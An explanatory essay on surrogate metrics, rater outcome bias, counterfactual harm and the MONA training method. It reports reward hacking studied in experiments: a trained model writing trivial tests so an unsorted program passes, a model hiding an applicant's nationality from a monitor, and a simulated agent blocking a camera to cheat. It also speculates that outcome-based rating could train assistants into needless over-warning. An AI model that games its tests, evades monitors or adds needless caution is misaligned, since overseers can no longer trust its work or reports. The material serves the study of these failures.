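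Measuring savings would fix this example, but recording everything an action does may still not be enough. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an unmeasured cause of both the surrogate and the outcome can make the index overestimate an effect or even get its sign wrong. Suppose an app's users with plenty of free time spend 60 minutes a day on it and 90% of them are still using it a year later, while busy users spend 20 minutes a day and 50% stay. An index that leaves out free time will associate each extra minute with one more percentage point of retention. If the developer adds notifications that keep everyone on the app for 10 more minutes a day, the index will predict a 10-point gain, but retention might fall by 5 points if the extra time only irritates people.

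*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that knowing the surrogate improves outcomes on average isn't enough either. An action may raise the surrogate mainly in the people who are harmed by raising it.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known case involves heart attacks, which often leave the heart prone to extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that doctors wanted to suppress these beats because they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping effectively. Drugs that suppressed them therefore seemed likely to prevent sudden deaths.

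The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, compared such drugs with a placebo. It randomised patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, so the surrogate had improved. After an average of 10 months, according to NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that total mortality was 2.5 times as high with the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and mortality from arrhythmia was 3.6 times as high (1.7 to 7.9).

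The organisers stopped this part of the trial early. A follow-up trial of another drug, ethmozine, also ended early because more patients died, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts. The drugs presumably caused dangerous rhythms in a way that counting extra beats did not detect, though the trial's investigators could not establish how.

This was a randomised trial with death as its outcome, so the evidence that the surrogate failed is very strong, though narrower than people sometimes assume. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the result from patients who had recently had a heart attack to people with quite different heart conditions. A surrogate's failure, like its success, may not carry over to other patients or treatments.

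### Why training on a surrogate makes the problem worse

The heart trial tested a few drugs, while an AI system in training may try millions of replies. Even if only a small fraction of those replies raise the surrogate measure without helping anyone, training can find them.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible replies. For 990 of them, the surrogate equals the true value, which is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The other 10 exploit the surrogate, scoring 12 while their true value is −5. The correlation between the surrogate and true value is about 0.84, which most people would consider excellent. A reply picked at random is worth 4.9 on average, and one picked at random from the top half by surrogate score is worth about 7.3, but the ten highest-scoring replies are all worth −5.

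Mild selection on this surrogate helps but strong selection does harm, so testing it under mild selection will mislead a developer about the effect of full training. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models stronger selection as a higher threshold $m$ on the proxy $M$, and studies how the average value of the goal among the cases above it, $\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m]$, changes as $m$ rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the results for the distributions that researchers have studied. Optimisation stays useful if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors in the proxy. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation stops helping and eventually does harm. An ordinary correlation is little help in predicting this, because it depends mostly on typical cases.

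Online platforms have met a version of this problem, which they call metric gaming. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. One participant described a platform finding in past experiments that engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60 days. If a team then sends everyone a notification every 7 days, 7-day engagement rises but no longer predicts 60-day engagement.

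Adding surrogates can help. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index fitted on informative advertisements, which people click because they are interested. An index based on clicks alone would overrate clickbait, which gets clicks but sells nothing. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would reveal much of the difference. But a system that learns from the index is rewarded for raising both measures, so this protection probably weakens as optimisation gets stronger.

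### Recommending for two months from a few days

Platforms run far more experiments than most AI developers could run on advice, and their experience with ordinary product changes is fairly reassuring. Participants in the workshop mostly agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time. They also found that the short-run version of the target metric is often hard to improve on as a surrogate. In GAIN, the naive estimate likewise had the right sign throughout, but at six quarters it was nearly twice the true effect.

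The exceptions are changes whose early and late effects go in opposite directions, and an optimiser might well find them. Facebook left a random group of users with weaker filters against clickbait and similar low-quality content. After a month they were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. In another Facebook experiment, sending only relevant notifications reduced the time people spent at first but increased it after a year. Participants also thought that published work overstates how common such reversals are, because reversals make interesting papers, and systematic public evidence is scarce.

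A short-run measurement can be a poor guide even when nobody is trying to game it. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) studied how Spotify, an audio streaming service, could recommend new podcasts that people will still be listening to two months later. A new podcast has no two-month record, and if Spotify waits for one, it must recommend the podcast in the meantime without evidence of whether listeners will stay with it. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) developed the method further in a longer paper, also called *Impatient Bandits*.

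For each listener who discovers a podcast, the method records whether they return on each of the next 60 days, and the reward is the number of days they do. The developers use older podcasts with complete records to estimate how each day's listening relates to every other day's. When a new podcast has three days of data, the model uses those relations to predict all 60 days and how uncertain the prediction is. The system then picks podcasts by Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each podcast from the model's predicted distribution and recommends the one with the highest value. A podcast whose value is uncertain sometimes gets a high draw, so the system still recommends it some of the time.

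Zhang and colleagues simulated this with real listening records from 200 podcasts. An algorithm that used only whether people returned on the second day kept making large mistakes throughout, and one that waited for full rewards did about as badly until day 60. The algorithm that updated every day did almost as well as one that saw each 60-day outcome immediately. When one podcast left the pool and a new one entered each day, the daily-updating algorithm accumulated less than half the regret of the second-day and full-reward algorithms. The method also did better in an A/B test on the live service, and Spotify now uses it.

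The paper also gives a bound on expected regret that is proportional to $e^{-V}$, so it shrinks as the early data becomes more informative. $V$ is the mutual information between the early listening records and the eventual rewards, which measures how much the records reduce uncertainty about the rewards. At $V = 0.69$ the bound is half what it would be with no useful early data. If the early records contain no information about the rewards, as with a harm that only surfaces in month six, $V$ is zero and the system gains nothing by watching them.

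Complete records are still essential. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the relations learned from older podcasts with an uninformative starting guess, the daily updates were no better than waiting. Unlike the surrogate index, the model treats early listening as an imperfect indicator and keeps correcting its estimate until the full reward arrives.

Other companies build learned predictions into training. *GenRec* (2026) describes a Netflix model whose training gives more weight to viewing choices that historical data links to long-term satisfaction. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, that add credit for later activity and subtract it for brief, shallow looks at a post, which predict poor long-term outcomes. Both methods avoid rewarding every click equally. However,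 Netflix's weights depend on how strongly an event correlates with later outcomes, so the problem in the example of users with more free time could affect them too.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) evaluated a policy trained on a surrogate index using revenue 18 months later. After the first month, the index recovered the effect on revenue well, while policies trained directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the status quo. The index-based policy performed much like one trained on the true outcome, but Sigerson and colleagues caution that this comparison had little statistical power.

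In all this work, the late outcome is something the company wants, such as revenue or continued use. Even a perfect prediction of 60 days of listening would not show whether listeners were glad they spent the time. People's early ratings can also mislead.

### When a shorter hospital stay earns reward

Designers of medical reinforcement learning systems have to choose among outcomes that arrive at very different times. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) reviews systems that learn to make treatment decisions, send patient reminders and allocate staff. Death is an important but rare outcome, so it provides little signal. Length of stay is available for every patient, but a system rewarded for short stays may discharge people too early. Adherence to treatment is also easy to record, but it does not measure whether the treatment helps.

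Hospital records would make length of stay look like a better surrogate for patients' outcomes than it is. Healthier patients generally go home sooner, so short stays are correlated with good outcomes in the records. But a system that sends sick patients home sooner shortens their stays without making them healthier.

Developers often try to solve this with a composite reward that penalises both long stays and deaths, but then the policy depends on the weights, which the data can't determine. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for each day in hospital, and discharging a certain patient two days early raises the risk of death from 2% to 5%. Early discharge avoids 2 points of penalty. If the penalty for a death is 50 points, the added risk raises the expected penalty by $0.03 \times 50 = 1.5$ points, so the system discharges the patient early. If the penalty for a death is 100 points, the added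 risk raises it by 3 points, and the patient stays.

Zhao therefore wants developers to report how the policy changes when they vary the reward. If small changes in the weights produce very different policies, the objective has a problem, and developers should not simply choose the best-scoring version. Zhao also argues that developers should enforce absolute clinical limits as rules, because a system can trade away even a large penalty. These precautions are sensible but cannot reveal a harm that every candidate reward omits. The review also reports that many policies score well on old records but few have been tested prospectively, so premature discharge here is a foreseeable failure of the reward that has not been measured.

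### Checking the surrogate against fresh outcomes

In practice, designers need to keep collecting late outcomes from the current system and re-estimate the surrogate whenever the system starts acting in new ways. Old records cannot show how a new model might exploit the surrogate, because they contain none of that model's actions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that a proxy needs to be validated under the selection pressure it will guide.

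To check a surrogate, the developer gives a new model to a random group of users, keeps others on the old one, and follows both groups until the late outcome arrives. If the surrogate predicted the difference between the groups correctly, the developer can keep using it for similar changes. If it didn't, the developer refits it and looks for what it missed. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that even a few long experiments are very valuable for checking a surrogate. They also warn that a surrogate fitted to experiments on notifications may be misleading for changes to ranking. This limits how far a shared library of indices, which Athey and colleagues propose, could replace local checks.

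Detecting a smaller effect requires many more people. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the developer needs about 780 people in each group to detect the fall from 60% to 53% in the career example, and about 38,000 in each to detect a fall from 60% to 59%. The developer must also recruit extra people to make up for those who don't answer the survey a year later.

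Re-estimating a surrogate takes more data than checking one. To learn an index from experiments alone, a platform needs at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and many platforms have too few. Teams also stop experiments that are clearly going badly. This is right for users, but it leaves little evidence about harmful changes for estimating the index. Long experiments also take engineering work and keep some people on the worse version for longer.

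Developers can get some earlier warning that a surrogate is failing by using the first six weeks of data to predict the outcome at month three, then checking that prediction at month three. This check can detect a surrogate that fails by month three, but not one that first fails in month ten.

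## Telling a bad decision from bad luck

A developer who has waited for a late outcome and traced it to one piece of advice still has to allow for chance. The user with the job offer might ask about the firm's clients, hear nothing worrying and accept, only for a fire to close the firm in her third month. Her year would go badly even though the advice was good. Similarly, careless advice often turns out fine.

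We can judge advice *ex ante*, by what the assistant could have known when giving it, including facts it could easily have asked about. We can also judge it *ex post*, by what followed.

Suppose an action has a 90% chance of bringing +1 and a 10% chance of bringing −2. Its expected value is

$$0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.7$$

so, judged ex ante, it beats an alternative that is certain to bring 0.5. A rater who sees only the outcome will agree nine times out of ten. In the tenth case she compares −2 with 0.5 and marks the action down, although the decision was the same every time.

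### When averaging removes the error

One unlucky case does little damage if training averages over many. With ten cases, two losses bring the gamble's average below 0.5, and the chance of at least two is 26%. With 100 cases, it takes 17 losses, and the chance of at least that many is about 2%. Given enough independent cases, the average ex post score approaches 0.7, so the developer doesn't need raters who can recognise bad luck.

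Averaging observed outcomes works poorly when the bad outcome is rare and severe. Suppose an action brings +1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and −2,000 in the remaining one, for an expected value of about −1. A developer who observes 500 outcomes has a 61% chance of seeing no disaster and scoring the action at 1. A developer who sees one disaster gets an average of about −3. Neither estimate is close to the true value, and developers usually have enough cases for a better one only after deployment.

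Bad luck can also affect many users at once. If a recession hits the city, thousands of people who took good advice to move there will report a bad year, and collecting more reports from that year won't average out the recession's effect.

Nor does averaging help if raters punish losses more than they credit gains. If a rater counts each loss at $\lambda$ times its true size, her average score for the gamble is $0.9 - 0.2\lambda$, which is below 0.5 once $\lambda$ exceeds 2. At $\lambda = 3$ the score is 0.3, and more data only makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. (If the people affected really mind losses that much, the loss was worse than −2 to begin with and the rater is right.)

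The comparisons that RLHF normally uses can err in the opposite direction. A rater who compares one outcome of the gamble with the sure 0.5 prefers the gamble 90% of the time, whether the loss is −2 or −20. At −20 the gamble's expected value is −1.1, but a reward model fitted to those choices will still rank it above the sure 0.5. If raters always pick the better outcome, their choices don't show how much better it was.

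### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people judge a decision by its result even when they know everything the decision maker knew. In the first of five experiments, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, though 8% of people who have the operation die from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher after a success than after a failure. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias too.

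In a medical case, a rater might suspect that the physician knew more than the description mentions. The third experiment used a monetary gamble to rule this out. Forty people rated, on a scale from −30 to 30, a man's choice between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300. A fair roulette wheel decided the gamble, and he learned the result whichever option he chose.

| His choice | Result of the gamble | Average rating |
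|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Won | 7.5 |
| Gamble | Lost | −6.5 |
| Sure $200 | Would have won | 9.3 |
| Sure $200 | Would have lost | 15.1 |

The gambler's rating was 14 points lower when he lost than when he won. Even the man who took the sure $200 was rated almost 6 points lower when the gamble he had refused would have won. Weighted by how often each outcome would occur, the ratings average 4.7 for gambling and 10.5 for the sure option. A model trained on many such ratings would therefore learn to take the $200, though the gamble is worth $240 on average. Taking the $200 needn't be a mistake, because many people sensibly prefer certainty. But nobody rated the choices without knowing the result, so we can't tell how much the ratings reflect that preference and how much they reflect outcome bias.

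In the last experiment, students tended to judge a classmate by outcomes, even though this favoured the worse decision. They considered letting the classmate choose decks of cards for both of them, with a red card winning them $20 each. In one version, the classmate drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary deck, half of it red. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few reds, than after a red one. But when the classmate had drawn red, switched and won again, 13 students became more willing to let them decide and only one became less willing. When the classmate had drawn black, switched and lost again, three became more willing and 12 less.

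Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome is reasonable evidence of a bad decision if the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. Raters of AI systems are often in that position. But people keep judging decisions by their outcomes even when they do know what the decision maker knew.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Even the 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count gave higher ratings after success, 1.71 against 0.96. The gap between success and failure was 1.36 points when a physician had made the choice and 0.86 when the patient had. Raters may therefore judge a bad outcome more harshly when an assistant decides for a user than when the user decides for herself.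 The study used a single scenario, and again nobody rated the decision without an outcome, so it isn't clear whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

### Hindsight bias

A rater who knows the outcome may also overestimate how predictable it was. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an obscure event, such as the war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible endings. Some read only the passage, while others also read that one of the four endings had happened, which was often false.

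Students who weren't told the ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Reporting an ending raised the probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 points on average. Fischhoff then asked a new group to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and the average increase was still 9.2 points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed relevant. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. Similarly, a rater who knows that the small firm failed may decide that one vague comment about its clients was an obvious warning.

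Replications of the second experiment disagree. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found a clear effect among 890 people, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all their comparisons. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists another failure, but the result is reported in almost the same words as that of Seda and colleagues, so the two may be one study. The size of hindsight bias in this task is uncertain, but the evidence for outcome bias in the bypass case is firmer.

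Seeing outcomes can both bias people and teach them. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes earlier experiments in which people learned the true values of some objects. Afterward, they remembered their guesses as more accurate than they had been, but they also made better estimates for new objects. A developer who never showed raters any outcomes would lose this benefit.

### What to ask a rater who knows the outcome

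Developers who collect ratings after the outcome, as in RLHS, should ask "How did your year go?" rather than "How good was this advice?" To rate the advice, the user has to infer the quality of a decision from one result, and both biases can distort her answer. She knows better than anyone how her year went, and she can report it without ignoring what she has learned since the decision. Averaging over many ratings can reduce the effect of luck, though rare disasters and recessions remain a problem.

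To judge a single piece of advice by what was known when it was given, a developer can show a reviewer the conversation and the facts available then, and withhold the outcome. Telling the reviewer to ignore the outcome is probably not enough, since that instruction did little to help Fischhoff's students. The developer should also mix in cases that went well, or the reviewer will soon guess that every case went badly. If the reviewer must know the outcome, describing the decision maker's intentions first may help. Aiyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which this reduced outcome bias.

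A simulator can run the same decision many times, which is impossible in real life. A rater who sees nine good years and one bad one has a fair picture of the gamble, as long as the simulator's probabilities are accurate.

Without such precautions, we might expect an assistant to become too cautious. It loses little by giving a warning when things go well, but when they go badly, a missing warning looks like an obvious omission in hindsight. The assistant could therefore learn to list every risk it can think of.

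### Blaming an action and revising an objective

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that harmful outcomes cannot by themselves establish that a system was misaligned, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. Intentions are also easy to reconstruct afterwards, because nobody can observe them directly and the word "intention" may refer to an instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless people settle which of these counts before the outcome, they can later call almost any harm "unintended". "Misaligned" then becomes a label for every failure, and no evidence could show that the label was wrong.

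Großmann therefore wants to assess systems against targets fixed beforehand, and compares this to negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. It would have done what people wanted, given their intentions and knowledge that year. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, the system could count as misaligned under a criterion applied after the fact. That verdict would also depend on how many years of consequences we counted.

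The analogy with negligence is helpful, but the legal standard doesn't remove hindsight, because a court applies it knowing that harm occurred. Baron and Hershey mention malpractice suits as a setting where outcome bias could be harmful. Recording the target and the system's information before the outcome would leave reviewers less to reconstruct. Großmann's claim is also weaker for patterns of harm than for single cases. If the gamble with a 10% chance of loss loses in 30 of 100 independent cases, luck is a very poor explanation, and whoever estimated the odds probably got them wrong.

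Late outcomes can also show that the objective was wrong. Suppose the developer told the assistant to maximise users' income after one year, and it did this well. Two years later, a survey finds that many of those users are lonely. The assistant's advice was not at fault, given its objective and the information it had, but the developer now has good reason to change the objective.

One of Großmann's own examples supports this reply. An AI system helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Then a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction. The system did nothing wrong when it helped, but the developer may want it to refuse such requests from then on. Großmann accepts that human values are contested and change over time, so a target set before an action can't stay fixed permanently.

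It therefore makes sense for developers to decide separately whether an action was at fault and whether the objective needs revising. Fault depends on what the system could have known and what its objective required when it acted. When revising the objective, developers can also use everything that has happened since. If they revise objectives only when they find a faulty action, the income objective stays in place, because no single reply was wrong. If they treat every bad outcome as a fault, they penalise the sound advice given to the user whose firm burned down. Fischhoff similarly argues that when people have limited information, some failures are inevitable, and that harshly criticising the decision-maker without also improving the system they worked in is unfair and self-defeating.

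### Counterfactual harm

A bad year after good or bad advice doesn't show that the advice made the year worse. The user's old employer might have closed as well. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under some default action $\bar{a}$. With a finite number of possible outcomes, the definition is

$$h(a, x, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar{a}} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\, \max\{0,\; U(\bar{a}, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}$$

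The agent took action $a$ in circumstances $x$, and outcome $y$ followed. $Y_{\bar{a}}$ is the outcome the default would have produced, and $U$ is the user's utility. For each outcome $y^*$ that the default might have led to, the formula takes the amount by which the user would have been better off under the default, or zero if she would have been worse off. It weights each amount by the probability of $y^*$, given what actually happened. Averaging $h$ over an action's possible outcomes gives its expected harm, which can be calculated before the action is taken.

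For example, suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive, so the two treatments score the same under an objective that counts survivors.

The default here is no treatment, and survival is worth 1 and death 0. Treatment 1 kills nobody, so its expected harm is zero. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. A treatment's expected benefit is the chance that it saves a patient who would otherwise have died.

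| Treatment | Survival | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In both rows, benefit minus harm is 0.3, the gain in survival over no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected utility minus the default's always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to extra harm that comes with equal extra benefit. To make it favour treatment 1, they subtract $\lambda h$ from the utility, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. In a model of the drug aripiprazole fitted to trial data, lowering the dose from its most effective level could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the effect.

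Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, an assistant manages Alice's $80 investment and can scale it up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. With the example's numbers, an assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, because it does better by scaling the investment up if its aversion to variance is weak, or by cancelling it if its aversion is strong. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never lowers Alice's expected return.

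Richens and colleagues also prove a result that applies to ratings given after the outcome. If an objective scores only the circumstances, the action and what followed, then under mild conditions some change in the environment will make it favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the developer retrains the agent after the change. The theorem does not show that such a change is likely.

The difficulty is choosing the default. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo for judging a medicine and standard clinical practice for judging a negligent decision, but advice has no obvious default. Suppose the assistant encouraged the user to accept, the firm failed, and her year was worth −10, when declining would have been worth 0. If the default is that she declines, the harm is 10. If the default is no advice, and half of people like her accept anyway, the harm is 5. If the default is last year's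 assistant, which told everyone to accept, the harm is 0.

The default also determines whether excessive caution counts as harm. Suppose the assistant talks her out of a sound job worth 10 points. This counts as no harm if the default is staying where she is, but as 10 points of harm if the default is accepting the job, as she would otherwise have done. A developer who used staying put as the default and penalised harm heavily would train the assistant to recommend staying put.

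A rival definition uses a default level of utility instead of a default action. In simple cases, an action is harmful if it leaves someone below that level when other available actions would have left them better off. Richens and colleagues object that this definition labels some harmless actions harmful and is practical only for simple models. Someone would still have to choose the default level.

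Even with an agreed default, nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person otherwise. A trial of treatment 2 would show only that 50% of patients survive without it and 80% with it, which is compatible with any expected harm from 0 to 0.2. Calculating the figure of 0.1 requires a causal model of how the treatment works, and for most of their results Richens and colleagues assume the agent has one. For career advice, the developer would need a model of how the user's year would have gone had she stayed, and most of the evidence would have to come from people who did stay.

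## Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

Outcome scores are fairer when they account for luck and for what would have happened anyway. But a system that acts several times before receiving its score may be able to influence the score itself.

Suppose the assistant supports the user throughout her first year in the new job, and the developer trains it on the score from a questionnaire she fills in at the end. The assistant drafts the questionnaire as one of its first tasks, and could ask whether she is better off than in her old job, or only whether she still has a job. The second question makes a high score more likely however the year goes. Reinforcement learning credits early actions with the rewards that follow them, so training on the final score teaches the assistant to write easy questions. Better credit assignment would make this worse, because it would trace the high score more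 accurately to the easy question.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking and defines it as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and depends on at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. The easy question earns no reward until the user answers it. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters the person rating it.

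Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward, which only works if the overseer can tell that the behaviour is bad. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a method that doesn't require the overseer to detect bad behaviour, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It rewards each action for how useful an overseer expects it to be, instead of passing later scores back to earlier actions.

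### Replacing later rewards with a prediction

In state $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a$ that maximises

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the sum adds up every later reward until the episode ends at step $T$, with discount factor $\gamma$. The sum is what makes the system plan ahead, but it also carries an inflated later score back to the step that inflated it. MONA drops the sum and maximises

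$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose the overseer rates the thorough questionnaire 0.8 and the easy one 0.6. The user's answers later average 0.5 on the thorough questionnaire and 0.9 on the easy one. Ignoring discounting, ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours the easy questionnaire, 1.5 to 1.3. MONA uses only the overseer's ratings, so it favours the thorough one. The overseer doesn't have to realise that the easy questionnaire would inflate the later score, and only has to judge it slightly less useful.

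*MONA*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah that shares the paper's short title, distinguishes two sources of foresight. A system trained in the ordinary way can find any plan that raises later rewards, including plans nobody understands. With MONA, the foresight comes from the reward, so training encourages only those long-term plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

The change to the training procedure is small. The developer collects complete attempts as usual, cuts each one into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and trains on each step as if it were a whole episode. Approval can come from a person, a model trained on human judgements, or a research team that spends weeks on one question. It must not come from the observed result or from step-by-step rewards worked out backwards from results. This rules out RUDDER's redistributed rewards, because RUDDER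 learns them from final scores.

Some developers already reward individual steps, which they call "process supervision", but they often train the system to maximise the sum of those rewards. The system therefore still has an incentive to take a step because it will raise the rewards for later steps.

In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, pointed out that RLHF as developers usually practise it is nearly MONA already, because it optimises one reply at a time. A thumbs-up for the job-offer advice is foresight feedback on a single step. MONA makes a difference for agents that take many actions. Lindner suggested that instead of letting an agent work for a day and scoring the result, a developer might let it work for an hour and judge whether its approach is good.

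### Which later events the system has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precise with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from actions to the states they affect, from each state to the next, and from states to rewards. A system has a control incentive on a quantity if it could get more reward by controlling that quantity directly. The diagram shows this incentive whenever a path of arrows leads from the action, through the quantity, to a reward that counts in the objective.

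Their Theorem 3.1 concerns an agent taking action $a_i$, where $s_i$ now stands for the state that the action immediately affects:

- With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has a control incentive on all the states $s_i, \ldots, s_T$ and all the rewards $r_i, \ldots, r_T$.
- With MONA, that incentive covers only the immediate state $s_i$ and the action's own two rewards, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$. It does not extend to anything that happens later.

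The proof traces the arrows from an action to later rewards. In ordinary training, every later reward $r_j$ counts when training adjusts the action $a_i$, and the path $a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j$ links the two. In MONA, later rewards don't count when training adjusts $a_i$, so no path through a later state leads to a reward that affects the adjustment.

Even when the theorem holds, the agent has a reason to influence $r_i^A$, for instance by making its action look more useful to the overseer than it is. The theorem also covers only what training rewards. A model might still carry out a long plan for other reasons, such as goals it picked up before this training began.

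The theorem also cannot exclude accidents, because the first step of a hack may happen to be the step that looks best. The paper's appendix has an example of how misleading near-term rewards can be. Lindner describes it as two paths, with rewards of roughly 1, −10, 100 on the first and −1, 10, −100 on the second. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends up with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends up with −91. The short-sighted agent did better by luck, and with other numbers it could have done worse. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not claim that a shorter horizon always prevents hacking, though they think an agent is much less likely to stumble on a hack than to find one by optimising for it.

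### Writing the tests that grade the code

The main experiment resembles the questionnaire example. Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 649 short Python problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. In the first step, the model read a problem and wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. In the second, it wrote a program to solve the problem.

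A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, with no instruction to consider how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the fraction of tests it passed, using tests written by the model being trained, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program score. The researchers measured true performance with separate, reliable tests not used in training. Because the model was already good at such problems, they prompted it to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

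Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the program's score influenced how the model learned to write tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions were writing better programs, but their tests had started to differ. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of each word in a string, the ordinarily trained model tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tried whole sentences and single letters. After about 500 steps, the ordinarily trained model typically wrote one trivial test and repeated it ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, the MONA model wrote a program that sorts, while the ordinarily trained model tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. That program passed all ten tests, and it was eight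 characters shorter than one that sorts, which raised its reward by another 0.016.

Over all of training, the ordinary method earned more reward but did worse on the reliable tests, so a developer who saw only the reward would have chosen the wrong model.

Filan asked why MONA avoided trivial tests, since a trivial test can be fully correct and should earn full marks in the first step. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably gave broader tests higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He said the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. He considers it realistic for broader tests to score higher, because a person would find ten identical tests odd.

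The comparison between the methods still holds despite this objection, because both used the same scoring model as the overseer. That model mildly preferred broader tests, and MONA followed this preference while ordinary training overrode it. But the result depends on the overseer having such a preference. If the overseer were indifferent, MONA would neither encourage nor discourage trivial tests, so whether the trained model wrote them would depend on its behavior before training.

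An experiment on loan applications had a similar result. Ordinary training taught a model to pass on an applicant's nationality without a monitor detecting it and to use it in the decision, but training with MONA did not.

### Blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues studied longer sequences on a simulated 4-by-4 board with two boxes and a hole. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent gains 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. An episode lasts at most 50 moves.

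The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other into the hole unseen, and then pushing in the first. It receives a reward of 0.9 if it takes the honest route in 10 moves, and 1.8 if it cheats in 20.

To set the approval, the researchers first used a reward that the agent never saw to compute a policy that pushes exactly one box into the hole. They then based their approval of each of the agent's moves on how much reward that policy would be expected to earn afterwards. Blocking the camera doesn't help a policy that pushes in only one box, so the move earns no extra approval.

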